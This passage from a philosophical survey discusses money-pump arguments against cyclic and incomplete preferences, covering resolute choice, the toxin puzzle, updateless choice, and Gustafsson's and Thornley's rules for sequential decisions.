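Perhaps the candidate refuses C because adopting his plan has left him unable to do anything else. Separability is then trivially satisfied, because he has only one option at the last node. But this again changes the original problem, in which he could accept C. Gustafsson compares this with Ulysses, for whom sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied were two separate options. As with changing one's preferences, an exploiter could look for a case in which binding oneself to a plan costs more than the fee.

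It is also strange to think that deciding against an option makes someone unable to take it. A person who has decided to skip dessert can still eat it, and she knows this when the waiter comes round.

A better version of this idea is that she could eat dessert but doesn't reconsider whether to. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whom Thoma discusses, a habit of not reconsidering one's resolutions can be rational, provided it helps one get what one wants in the long run. Many people go running at six in the morning without asking themselves whether they feel like it. The candidate could likewise refuse the last offer without reconsidering.

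This version keeps the original tree, but it violates separability if keeping A is rational only because of the earlier plan. Thoma also thinks Holton is too quick to assume that the habit benefits someone whose preferences have changed. A habit that stops the viewer from watching the second episode does not best serve the preferences she has after the first.

### Wanting to be steadfast

The remaining account relies on a second-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences or about which of them to act on. The candidate still prefers C to A, but he also wants to be someone who sticks to his plans, and he wants this more than he wants C.

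Gustafsson objects that if steadfastness matters to the candidate, it belongs in his overall preferences, the ones the axioms of Expected Utility Theory apply to. This account then becomes the Fine-Grained Approach, which satisfies separability but changes the outcomes, and so the decision problem. Gustafsson rejects that approach because he thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. If the second-order preference stays outside the candidate's overall preferences, the candidate again acts against them and violates separability.

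One could answer that many people value steadfastness, and that it isn't obviously less worth caring about than prestige. A man who has abandoned every project he started might reasonably want to finish one. But a wish to be steady may not support the candidate's cyclic preferences. Thoma argues that someone who wants her choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts has a reason to avoid cyclic preferences altogether. The resolute candidate would swap A for C on an ordinary day but refuses to at the end of the dean's series of offers, so his dispositions aren't stable in this sense.

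### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that separates the benefits of having a plan from those of carrying it out. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scan shows that she has the intention, the money will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks the toxin.

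By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make her ill. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she won't drink it, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. She would gladly pay someone to force her to drink it, if the billionaire allowed that. A resolute agent forms the intention without paying anyone and then drinks the toxin.

Gauthier thinks drinking the toxin is rational, because a day of illness with $1 million is much better than no illness and no money, which is what the agent would have had if she hadn't intended to drink it. Bratman disagrees. On what he calls the standard view, whether an act is rational depends on how well it serves the ends the agent can still achieve, and drinking the toxin serves none of hers. He concludes that a rational person who knows all this can't reason her way to the intention, and so doesn't get the money.

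Bratman still thinks that people should often stick to their plans when tempted. Roughly, he thinks they should do so if they would later be glad to have followed through and would regret having given in. The television viewer will be glad she stopped after one episode, but the woman with the toxin, if she drinks it, will wish she had poured it away.

Drinking the toxin violates separability. Suppose a second woman has inherited $1 million and comes across a glass of the same toxin. She has the same two options, being rich and ill or being rich and well, and nobody thinks she should drink it.

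The resolute candidate is in much the same position as the woman with the toxin. He turned down A⁻ because he expected to keep A, and this saved him $20. By the time the dean offers him C, he has already saved the money, and refusing C saves him nothing more. He can also expect to regret refusing. So if it is irrational to drink the toxin, it seems irrational for the candidate to refuse C. A defender of resolute choice can reply that only people who really would drink the toxin get the million. But this shows at most that being such a person is advantageous, and Bratman can agree with that while denying that drinking is rational.

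### Cooperation between successive selves

McClennen also defends resolute choice by comparing an agent's successive selves to people who can cooperate. The television viewer prefers watching one episode to watching none, both before and after the first episode, so her earlier and later selves both do better if she is resolute than if she is sophisticated.

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses this comparison to develop methods for computing plans. He assumes that each self forms its preferences by looking only at its own part of the tree, so separability would hold if the selves didn't cooperate. The selves also share the goal of avoiding dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some cases.

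One of Jaffray's examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. With convenient numbers, a woman has these options:

- **Down:** She gets $1, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- **Up:** She sees how the coin lands and then places a bet for $100. She can always bet on red. After heads she can bet on black instead, and after tails on yellow, and she gets $2 extra for doing so.

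If she goes down, her chance of winning the $100 is exactly one third, because the coin evens out the unknown numbers of black and yellow balls. But if she goes up and the coin lands heads, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. She dislikes unknown odds, so she prefers to bet on red, and she does the same after tails. Going up therefore gives her a one-third chance of $100. Going down gives her the same chance plus an extra dollar, so a sophisticated chooser goes down.

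Yet she could have gone up and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. This plan wins in the same cases as going down and always pays $1 more. To get the extra dollar, she must give up separability by betting on black after heads, though she would bet on red if someone offered her only those two bets.

Jaffray's least demanding proposal for how her selves should cooperate is that each may take any step that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This rules out going down, but it allows the later selves to bet on red, because a plan of always betting on red isn't dominated. She would then lose the dollar she could have had by going down. In larger trees, the selves can even end up with a dominated plan, because each may take a step from a different undominated one.

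Jaffray therefore considers stronger cooperation, in which a later self accepts a choice it likes less, up to some limit. Suppose the woman treats the unknown chance of black as one in four. Betting on black is then worth $27 to her, including the extra $2, and betting on red is worth about $33.33. The plan succeeds if her later self is willing to give up $7 for it, but fails if the limit is $5.

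Resolute choice also makes plans harder to compute. An agent who satisfies both separability and dynamic consistency can solve a tree by working backwards from the end, because the best plan for the whole tree consists of the best plans for its parts (Bellman's principle). Without separability this principle fails, and in general she has to compare whole plans. Suppose an agent goes through five rounds, in each choosing between two options and then seeing how a coin lands. Working backwards, she has to make 341 choices between two options. If she has to compare whole plans, there are 2³¹ of them, which is more than two billion.

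Jaffray's compromise is to consider only a small number of undominated plans. He finds them by calculating as if the agent maximized her expected gains under various probabilities, which makes working backwards valid. She then chooses among these plans according to her real preferences, though the plan she would have liked best may not be among them.

None of this explains why a later self should cooperate. Jaffray suggests that successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other. Thoma objects that the later self never agreed to anything. Suppose a farmer comes back from a break to find his neighbour has harvested half his field unasked, hoping for help in return. It might be nice to return the favour, but refusing doesn't seem irrational if the farmer cares only about his own harvest. If the selves are instead only stages of one agent, people usually assume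 that the agent's new preferences replace her old ones.

Natalie Gold proposes a way round this by applying the theory of team reasoning to a person's successive selves. On this theory, people can ask "what should we do?" as well as "what should I do?" The viewer would then act as a person with a whole afternoon ahead of her, not as someone who exists only after the first episode. This explains how willpower could work, but someone who doubts that the later self must cooperate may also doubt that it must see itself as part of a team.

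### Judging a whole series of choices

Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) defends people with cyclic preferences by judging their choices as a series. One of her main cases is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up. But at setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would rather have stayed at 0.

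Andreou thinks the man's preferences can be rational but that he shouldn't always act on them. According to Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, Andreou argues that we compare options and also put them into categories, such as "good" or "terrible". Because the boundaries are vague, no single step clearly takes the man from a good life to a bad one. But a series of steps can, and Andreou thinks rationality requires him not to end up in a worse category than he had to. So he must stop at some point, although he would prefer to go up once more.

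For money pumps, Andreou adds a separate principle. An agent should not make a series of choices that leads to an option that is worse in one respect than another available option and otherwise the same. This rules out A⁻ for both the candidate and the job-seeker.

As it stands, though, the principle may be too strong. Gustafsson mentions cases in which an exploiter offers someone more and more money in an infinite series of trades but takes it all back, plus a fee, if she never stops. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Under the principle, she would be at fault whatever she did, even though there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less.

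Thoma agrees that we can judge whole series of choices, but she thinks that preferences alone are then enough to solve the candidate's problem. Under her Uncovered-Choice Rule, an agent may choose only options that no other available option covers. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything he prefers Y to. A covers A⁻, because the candidate prefers A to A⁻ and also to B, the only contract he prefers A⁻ to. Nothing covers A, B or C, so he may end up with any of them. Similarly, a setting with a lot of money and little pain would normally cover setting 1,000.

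But Thoma doesn't think preferences are the final standard. People form them by weighing the reasons for and against each option, and they can make mistakes. If someone preferred A⁻ to A while still wanting more money, he would do better to act on his wish for money than on that preference. Thoma thinks the same applies to Andreou's categories, since people can also be wrong about whether an option is good overall.

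Both proposals require some choices that violate separability, if the agent has to make each choice so that the series turns out well. In the original money pump, the candidate has already traded A for C and C for B when the dean offers him A⁻. If he considers only the remaining options, he should accept, because he prefers A⁻ to B. But if he applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to the whole series, he should refuse, because he could have had A. So Thoma's rule avoids Andreou's categories but still depends on options that the candidate has given up.

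### Updateless choice

An "updateless" agent goes further than a resolute one, because she doesn't need to have adopted a plan. She follows the policy she would have chosen before learning anything about her situation. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of this after the coin has landed tails. Paying now gets her nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. This violates separability, because she would refuse the same request if there had never been a heads branch. The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* appeals to updateless choice to reject separability, and with it Gustafsson's money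 pumps. However, many people find it absurd to hand over $100 because of a coin toss they have already lost, and they take the example as a reason to keep separability.

### When no preference opposes the plan

In most of these cases, the agent has to act against a preference she has at the time. The candidate must refuse C when he wants it, and the woman with the toxin must make herself ill. The job-seeker can keep to her plan without acting against a preference. Suppose she turns down A, planning to join the orchestra. At node 2 she has to pass over A⁻, but she doesn't prefer A⁻ to B.

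Gustafsson's objection that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference therefore doesn't apply to her. What he calls the Conservative Approach requires much less than McClennen's, since it asks people to keep to a plan only when they have no preference against doing so. It wouldn't help the candidate, who prefers C to A when the dean makes his last offer. But the job-seeker could follow it and still agree with Bratman that nobody should drink the toxin.

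## The money pump against incomplete preferences

Gustafsson at first assumes separability, rather than asking the job-seeker to stick to a plan. He asks which of the two choices that cost her $100 was the mistake, and concludes that she should have signed for A at once. He derives a general rule of caution from this, then constructs a longer series of offers in which following the rule leads her to pay for a job she already has.

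Much of his case for Expected Utility Theory depends on this argument. His argument for transitivity assumes that rational preferences are complete, and his argument for independence assumes that they are complete and transitive. He had argued earlier, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational people may have incomplete preferences.

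### Which choice was the mistake

The obvious candidate is picking A⁻. The job-seeker could avoid it by forward induction, which means deliberating on the assumption that her past choices were rational. Turning down A was rational only if she wasn't going to choose a worse version of it, so at node 2 she should take the orchestra job.

Gustafsson objects that she has no reason, at node 2, to care whether her earlier choice was rational. In a game, assuming that the other players have chosen rationally so far can help a player predict what they will do next. But at node 2 she is making her last choice and has nothing left to predict. Whether turning down A was rational depends on how good A was, and she can no longer have A. So his objection to forward induction is an application of separability.

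He also appeals to regret. Suppose she has just signed for A⁻ and wishes she had chosen differently. She prefers A, which she turned down at node 1, to the job she has, but she doesn't prefer B, which she turned down at node 2. So if she regrets anything, it should be turning down A.

Gustafsson rejects the view that turning down A was a mistake only because of what she did next, and would have been fine if she had then taken B. He held this view himself in a footnote to his earlier paper, but now objects that it makes the rationality of a choice depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose two women with the same preferences and beliefs both turn down A on Monday. On Tuesday, one takes B and the other takes A⁻. Nothing distinguished them on Monday, so it would be strange if only one had been irrational that day. Similarly, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is reckless whether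 or not another car is coming.

Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. What the women should do on Monday can depend on what they expect to do on Tuesday, but not on what they actually do then.

### Deriving the rule of caution

Gustafsson's argument against turning down A has four premises:

1. *The Irrationality of Single Sourings.* Suppose someone who knows her whole tree can take X or move on to a choice between a souring of X and something else. If she prefers X to the souring, it is irrational for her to move on and then take the souring.
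2. *The Principle of Rational Decomposition.* If someone whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.
3. *Decision-tree separability.*
4. *The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.*

The first premise is slightly broader than the ban on paying for what one could have kept for free, because it also applies to the job-seeker, who was offered A but never held it.

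Suppose the job-seeker's beliefs and preferences, including her preferential gap, are not irrational, and she turns down A and then picks A⁻. The first premise implies that this series of choices is irrational, and the second implies that at least one of the choices is too. At node 2 she can reach only A⁻ and B. Someone who had only ever had those two offers could accept A⁻, since she doesn't prefer B to it. Separability implies that the job-seeker can accept A⁻ too, so the irrational choice was turning down A.

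Now suppose she takes B instead. Her beliefs and preferences at node 1 would have been the same if she had taken A⁻, because choosing differently on Tuesday would not have changed what she thought on Monday. We have just seen that turning down A would have been irrational if she had taken A⁻. By the fourth premise, whether turning down A was irrational can't depend on what she does later, so it was irrational even though she took B.

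The same reasoning works for any tree in which someone can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a souring of X. If she prefers X to X⁻, doesn't prefer Y to X⁻, and knows all this in advance, she must take X. Gustafsson calls this result Minimal Unidimensional Precaution.

This rule is surprisingly strict. If the job-seeker could choose directly between A and B at node 1, she could take either. But because A⁻ will be on offer alongside B, the rule forbids her to turn down A to get B. It does save her from the loss, since if she signs for A at once, she never gets the chance to take A⁻.

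This derivation uses separability to show that choosing A⁻ was not irrational. Without it, the first two premises imply only that one of her two choices was irrational, and she could say that the irrational one was her choice of A⁻.

### Can a series be irrational if no choice in it is?

The argument also needs the Principle of Rational Decomposition. Without it, someone who accepts separability could still defend turning down A by saying that each choice was fine and only the combination was irrational. This is the position called Sequence in Elga's discussion of Sally's two bets.

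Gustafsson thinks such a requirement would be useless in practice because nobody can choose a whole series at once. If the job-seeker's series of choices was irrational but no single choice in it was, she violated no requirement at any moment, so it is unclear how the requirement could have helped her avoid the loss.

A requirement on a series of choices usually takes effect at the last step. A man who has promised to visit his mother this week can put it off every day until Sunday, but then he has to go. His case satisfies separability because one of his options on Sunday is to break a promise. If the job-seeker cares only about the work and the pay, her options at node 2 don't differ in this way from those of someone who never had the better offer. Under separability, she therefore can't avoid the bad series by ruling out A⁻ at node 2, and has to avoid it at node 1.

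In some well-known cases, two acts seem permissible on their own but not together. Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient, taking neither would leave her ill, and taking both would kill her. She will in fact take neither. If we compare each act only with its omission, she may take the first medicine, and she may take the second, but she may not take both. Gustafsson replies that cases like this involve a single choice situation. If she swallows one medicine and an hour later has to decide about the other, taking it is plainly a mistake.

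Another possible counterexample is Warren Quinn's self-torturer. The principle covers only people whose preferences are not irrational, and Gustafsson excludes the self-torturer because his preferences are cyclic. This answer depends on Gustafsson's separate argument against cyclic preferences.

Rabinowicz's counterexample, which Gustafsson discusses, is aimed directly at preferential gaps. It uses the job-seeker's two rankings, one with B at the top and the other with B at the bottom. She turns down A for B, which the first ranking supports, and then gives up B for A⁻, which the second supports. Neither choice seems irrational, but the series is irrational because both rankings put A above A⁻.

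Gustafsson answers that this job-seeker is myopic. At node 1 she compares A with B as if moving on would give her B, when she should also consider that she might take A⁻. Rabinowicz therefore suggested adding that she is mistakenly confident that she will take B. Gustafsson replies that the guidance problem remains, because the irrationality of the series still doesn't guide her away from it at any moment.

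The amended example seems stronger than this reply suggests. The job-seeker turned down A because she expected to get B, which was acceptable to her. Then she did something that anyone with her preferences and those two offers could do. If we can't find a moment when she should have chosen differently, we could conclude that her series of choices wasn't irrational. We would then reject the Irrationality of Single Sourings and keep the Principle of Rational Decomposition.

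Rabinowicz suggests, when he discusses resolute choice, that rationality is a local rather than a global requirement on actions. If that is right, two rational choices can together produce a bad result. Gustafsson would say that this is hard to believe of someone who knew every offer in advance and still ended up $100 poorer with nothing in return. His reply is reasonable, but it is much more convincing if she could foresee her later choice than if she was honestly mistaken about it.

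### Someone who is sure what she will do

Suppose the job-seeker knows that when she can't rank her options, she always settles the choice in favour of music. At node 1 she is then certain that she would take B at node 2. Turning down A therefore seems no riskier than choosing B over A directly, so she seems to need no precaution. But Minimal Unidimensional Precaution still requires her to sign for A.

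Gustafsson points out that his derivation assumes nothing about what she expects to do. Its premises should therefore be as plausible for someone who is certain what she will do as for someone who isn't. He suspects that people confuse this objection with another, that someone with a settled habit would be irrational to break it at node 2. This second objection would block his argument, but only by rejecting separability, since a woman without the habit could accept A⁻.

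He is right that the derivation doesn't mention her expectations, but we can also take its result as a reason to doubt the premises. Suppose the music lover surprises herself at node 2 and picks A⁻, which is acceptable by separability. If we keep the other premises, we have to say that she was irrational at node 1, even though she had excellent evidence then that she would join the orchestra. It seems more natural to say that she made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

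The Irrationality of Single Sourings requires the music lover to know the tree but not her own later choices. If someone can rationally lose money to a better-informed exploiter, perhaps she can also rationally lose money because she is wrong about what she will choose later. We could restrict the premise to people who have made no such mistake, but then the argument would not show that the music lover has to sign for A.

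But this restriction wouldn't be enough to defend preferential gaps. Gustafsson needs only one possible case, so he could replace the music lover with someone who has the same gap but no settled habit and no idea which job she would take. To answer that case, a defender of gaps would have to say that rationality requires people with gaps to have a suitable habit and follow it.

### A cautious form of backward induction

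Since the job-seeker can't predict what she will do at node 2, Gustafsson proposes a cautious version of backward induction that doesn't need an exact prediction. It considers every outcome that an option could lead to if all the later choices were acceptable. Call these the option's allowed outcomes. Choosing X over Y is irrational if both of these conditions hold:

- Some allowed outcome of X is less preferred than some allowed outcome of Y.
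- No allowed outcome of Y is less preferred than any allowed outcome of X.

At node 1, moving on has the allowed outcomes A⁻ and B, and signing has only A. She prefers A to A⁻, and she prefers neither A⁻ nor B to A. So this rule, which Gustafsson calls precautionary backward induction, requires her to sign. He writes that moving on has "no potential upside" but does have a potential downside. He considers this argument slightly less conclusive than the derivation from the four premises.

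The claim that there is no upside sounds right if A and B are equally good. If she were indifferent between them, even a tiny chance of ending up with A⁻ would be a reason to sign for A. But it is less convincing if she has a preferential gap. Suppose her two rankings give the jobs these values:

| | A | A⁻ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking that favours music | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Ranking that favours law | 10 | 9 | 4 |

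Let p be the probability that she takes B at node 2. On the ranking that favours music, moving on has an expected value of

10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p,

which is more than 4 if p is greater than 1/7. On the ranking that favours law, moving on is always worse than signing. So unless she is fairly sure that she would take A⁻, her rankings disagree about what to do at node 1. If she treats her later choice as a gamble, she has a preferential gap between signing and moving on, and neither is irrational.

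This objection weakens the independent support that Minimal Unidimensional Precaution gets from the idea of avoiding pointless risks. The risk of A⁻ isn't pointless for someone torn between two careers, because she may get the one she is half inclined to think is much better. The objection doesn't refute the derivation of the rule, which doesn't use probabilities.

### Four offers from a recruiter

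Precaution protects the job-seeker in the two-node tree, but not in every tree. In one of Hammond's examples, which Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump, she has to choose between two pairs of offers. One is A⁻ and B, and the other is A and B⁻, where B⁻ is the orchestra job with $100 less pay. If she chooses the first pair, she may end up with A⁻ when she could have had A. If she chooses the second, she may end up with B⁻ when she could have had B. Precaution doesn't help her, because both pairs carry the same kind of risk. But she isn't forced to lose money, since each pair includes a job at full pay.

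Gustafsson's main argument uses a longer tree, the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the job-seeker already has a contract for A. A recruiter says he will make her up to four offers and will stop as soon as she accepts one. A⁼ is job A with $200 less.

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $100 and keeps the law job (A⁻) | Node 2 |
| 2 | She pays $200 and keeps the law job (A⁼) | Node 3 |
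| 3 | She swaps the law job for the orchestra job (B) | Node 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the law job for the orchestra job with $100 less (B⁻) | She keeps A |

She can keep A for free by refusing all four offers. As before, she prefers more money to less in the same job. She also has a preferential gap between B and every version of the law job, and between A and B⁻. If $200 were enough to give her a preference between the jobs, the recruiter could use smaller amounts.

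She reasons back from the last offer.

- At node 4, she chooses between B⁻ and A. She prefers neither, so either is acceptable. By separability, it makes no difference that she has just refused B.
- At node 3, she can take B or move on to a choice between B⁻ and A. B⁻ is a souring of B, and she doesn't prefer A to B⁻. By Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, she must take B.
- At node 2, she can therefore have A⁼ by accepting or B by refusing. She prefers neither, so she might do either.
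- At node 1, she can take A⁻ or move on to what is in effect a choice between A⁼ and B. A⁼ is a souring of A⁻, and she doesn't prefer B to A⁼. By Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, she must take A⁻.

So she pays $100 to keep a job she already had. The pump is forcing because its only step is accepting the first offer, which rationality requires her to do. The recruiter is therefore certain to get the money, unlike the exploiter in the two-node tree.

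She would pay to get rid of someone whose offers she is free to refuse, because she can't count on herself to refuse them all. At node 3 she would have to give up the law job for the orchestra, even though she doesn't prefer the orchestra, because refusing might lead her to accept the same job for less. Since this rules out keeping A, her only choice at node 1 is between paying $100 now and risking paying $200 later.

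The argument uses separability directly at nodes 4 and 2. At node 4, separability makes B⁻ acceptable to someone who has refused B, and at node 2 it makes A⁼ acceptable to someone who has refused A⁻. It is also one of the premises behind the rule she applies at nodes 3 and 1. If she could rule out B⁻ at node 4 because she had refused B, she could safely refuse the third offer and keep A.

Someone could also blame the rule of caution for her loss. The rule saves her $100 in the two-node tree but costs her $100 here. If she weighed the chances at node 3 instead, she could refuse B whenever she thought she would probably keep A, and the recruiter could no longer rely on getting paid. Gustafsson replies that the rule follows from his four premises, so a critic has to say which premise is false.

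If small differences in money leave her gap in place, the recruiter can demand much more. Gustafsson extends the tree backwards by adding earlier rounds of offers, each with slightly higher prices than the round after it. Before the first round, she can pay a large sum to avoid the whole series, and by the same reasoning she pays it.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

The usual worry about backward induction applies to the recruiter's tree, since the job-seeker may not trust her own rationality after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this problem with a money pump in which each recommended move ends the series, but in the recruiter's tree the job-seeker may refuse the second offer and face further choices.

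Gustafsson therefore gives a second argument with a weaker assumption. She needs to be rational, and to trust that she will be, only at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice. The argument rules out these nodes one by one:

1. Suppose she could refuse the first three offers without being irrational. At node 4 she would still be rational, and might choose either B⁻ or A. By the rule of caution, refusing the third offer would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
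2. Suppose she could refuse the first two offers without being irrational. We have just seen that she can't also rationally refuse the third, so she would accept it and get B. At node 2 she might therefore take A⁼ or move on to B. By the rule of caution, refusing the first offer would then be irrational, which is again a contradiction.
3. Suppose she could refuse only the first offer without being irrational. She would then have to accept the second and pay $200. At node 1 she would be choosing between paying $100 and paying $200, so refusing the first offer would be irrational after all.

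The job-seeker has to pay the $100 whichever supposition we start from. This seems to answer the worry about backward induction, at least for people who already accept the rule of caution. It doesn't answer critics who think she can be sure of keeping A at node 4, since we assume in the first step that she might take B⁻.

### Gaps that are sensitive on one side

The fourth offer works only if a pay cut at the orchestra leaves the job-seeker's comparison unsettled, as a pay cut at the law firm does. Gustafsson assumes this symmetry on the grounds that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and if this perplexity persists after a small loss on one side, it should also persist after a small loss on the other.

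The pump fails without this assumption. Suppose she would prefer A to the orchestra job with even the smallest pay cut. At node 4 she would keep A. At node 3 she would in effect be choosing between A and B, and could choose either. Since moving on from node 2 would lead to A or B, she would have no reason to pay $200 for A⁼. For the same reason, she wouldn't pay $100 at node 1. She would end up with one of the two jobs at full pay, and the recruiter would get nothing.

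However, a one-sided gap would be strange for someone with her two rankings. The ranking that favours music puts B well above A, so it still puts B⁻ above A if the orchestra's pay cut is small enough. The other ranking still puts A above B⁻, so she has a gap between A and B⁻ as well.

Some options may have no souring. Gustafsson considers someone who has a preferential gap between existing and never having existed. It is hard to see how never having existed could be made slightly worse. He sets this case aside because nobody will ever have to choose between her own existence and never having existed, and he restricts Expected Utility Theory to outcomes that could occur in a choice someone might face. Whether or not this restriction is right, the problem doesn't arise for people comparing jobs, since any salary can be lower. Symmetry therefore seems one of the safer assumptions in the argument.

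### From one possible loss to irrational preferences

Even if the recruiter would certainly get his money, it doesn't immediately follow that the job-seeker's preferences are irrational. Paying him is rational given her preferences and Gustafsson's rule. Rabinowicz's *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* describes pragmatic arguments of this kind as directed at a person's beliefs or preferences. To get from the loss to a fault in her preferences, Gustafsson relies on his view that there is no rational luck.

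A more modest conclusion would be that a person who expects to meet such a recruiter had better settle how her options compare. For the job-seeker, this might mean forcing herself to rank two very different lives to save $100, which she could reasonably think isn't worth it. Gustafsson would answer that being rational doesn't depend on such trade-offs.

Ranking everything would not protect her from all money pumps. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) considers people who have complete preferences but dislike relying on ambiguous evidence. Suppose a woman can bet on a fair coin or on a ball from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportion. She prefers betting on heads to betting on red, and betting on tails to betting on black, because she knows the coin's odds. Nobody can exploit her with the recruiter's four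 offers, because she has no preferential gaps.

But suppose she is about to find out whether the coin and the ball "match", which they do if the results are heads and red or tails and black. If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on black does. She will then be indifferent between the bets in each pair. If they don't match, heads goes with black and tails with red. Because her preferences are complete, she will then like one side of the coin at least as much as the other:

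- If she likes tails at least as much as heads, she will also like red at least as much as heads. She therefore starts out preferring heads to red, but knows that she will lose this preference whatever she learns.
- If she likes heads at least as much as tails, she will also like black at least as much as tails. In this case she knows that she will lose her preference for tails over black.

Elga and Gustafsson show that people who foresee such a reversal are open to a money pump. They conclude that these people's attitude to ambiguity is irrational *if* it is irrational to be vulnerable to money pumps. They leave open whether that vulnerability is irrational, whereas Gustafsson takes it to be so in his argument for Completeness.

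Elga and Gustafsson's argument also relies on an assumption similar to separability, namely that once the woman has learned something, only the possibilities compatible with it affect how she ranks her bets. If she knows that the coin and the ball don't match, it no longer matters to her what she would have won if they had matched. Elga and Gustafsson consider this assumption undemanding, but someone who agrees with Machina that past risks still matter would reject it.

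## Choice rules that take rejected options into account

The job-seeker pays the recruiter because she can't be sure what she'll do at node 4, where she might accept the orchestra job for $100 less after refusing it at full pay. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley defended a rule that removes this risk. Under the rule, someone who has turned down an option doesn't later choose anything she likes less than that option.

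At the second node of the two-node tree, she has turned down A and likes A⁻ less than A, so the rule requires her to take the orchestra job. She can therefore turn down the law firm's better offer with no risk of ending up $100 poorer. But a woman who had only ever been offered A⁻ and B could take either, so the rule fails the subtree test. It is history-dependent, meaning that what an agent may choose depends partly on branches she can no longer reach.

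### The recruiter's offers again

In the four-node pump, the recruiter offers the job-seeker A⁻, A⁼, B and B⁻ in turn, and she keeps A if she refuses them all. If she follows Thornley's rule and knows that she will, she can work back from the last offer as follows:

- At node 4, she has turned down B, so she doesn't accept B⁻. She keeps A.
- At node 3, she is therefore choosing between B and A. She prefers neither, and neither is worse than anything she has refused, so she may do either.
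- At node 2, refusing leads to A or B. Accepting would give her A⁼, which is worse than the A⁻ she has just refused, so she refuses.
- At node 1, refusing again leads to A or B. She prefers A to A⁻ and doesn't prefer A⁻ to B, so nothing requires her to pay the $100.

She ends up with one of the two jobs at full pay, and the recruiter gets nothing. Gustafsson's argument fails at node 4, so its other steps fail too. His rule of caution required her to take B at node 3 only because she might otherwise have accepted B⁻, and to pay $100 at node 1 only because she might otherwise have paid $200 at node 2.

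### What foresight adds

Thornley's rule depends only on past choices. At node 1 the job-seeker hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule alone would let her pay the recruiter $100. She refuses because she can see that she will keep A or get B if she doesn't pay.

Foresight also stops her from missing improvements. Suppose she holds A, and the recruiter offers to swap it for B. If she accepts, he will then offer to swap B for A⁺, the law job with $100 more. The rule alone would let her refuse the first swap. But if she looks ahead, she sees that accepting it leads to B or A⁺. Neither is worse than A, and she prefers A⁺ to A, so she should swap.

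John Wentworth suggested a simpler policy, under which an agent trades only for something she prefers to what she already has. This protects her from the recruiter's four offers, because she refuses them all and keeps A. But she also refuses to swap A for B when this is the only way to get A⁺, and so misses out on $100.

Suppose the job-seeker can take A or move on to a choice between A⁻ and A⁼. If she moves on, both remaining options are worse than A, which she turned down, so Thornley's rule permits neither. Foresight also prevents this problem, because if she reasons backwards, she sees at node 1 that moving on can only lead to something worse than A, and she takes A.

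### Why the rule never opposes a preference

The candidate for the university job could keep to his plan only by refusing a contract he wanted. Thornley shows that his own rule never requires such a refusal from someone who knows the whole tree, reasons backwards through it and has transitive preferences.

Suppose the rule allows option Q but excludes option P because the agent turned down X, which she prefers to P. If she preferred P to Q, then by transitivity she would also prefer X to Q, and the rule would exclude Q too. So she never prefers an excluded option to an allowed one. Since foresight keeps her out of positions where the rule excludes everything, she can always choose an allowed option without going against a preference.

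The university candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, shows why the proof depends on transitivity. By the dean's last offer he has turned down B, which he prefers to C, so Thornley's rule excludes C and leaves him with A, even though he prefers C to A. Like resolute choice, the rule protects him from the pump only by making him act against his preference.

The rule has no such drawback for the job-seeker, because she has no preference between A⁻ and B. By following it, she always avoids the $100 loss that she would suffer half the time if she tossed a coin.

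### The Caprice Rule

In 2008 the philosopher Brian Weatherson defended a related rule, which he called Caprice, in the debate about imprecise probabilities. It applies to people who, like Sally, have a range of probabilities and no exact one. Roughly, such a person may act on any probability in her range, even one picked on a whim, but a single probability has to support all her choices taken together.

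Sally may refuse either bet, because probabilities above 60% support refusing bet one and probabilities below 40% support refusing bet two. But she may not refuse both, because no single probability supports doing so. Thornley's rule gives the same result if "turning down" covers any outcome that she could have reached but gave up. By refusing bet one, Sally gave up a guaranteed $5, and getting nothing is worse, so she has to accept bet two.

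We can apply Caprice to the job-seeker by replacing the range of probabilities with her two rankings, one that favours music and one that favours law. The ranking that favours music supports turning down A and then taking B. Neither ranking supports turning down A and then taking A⁻, since both put A above A⁻.

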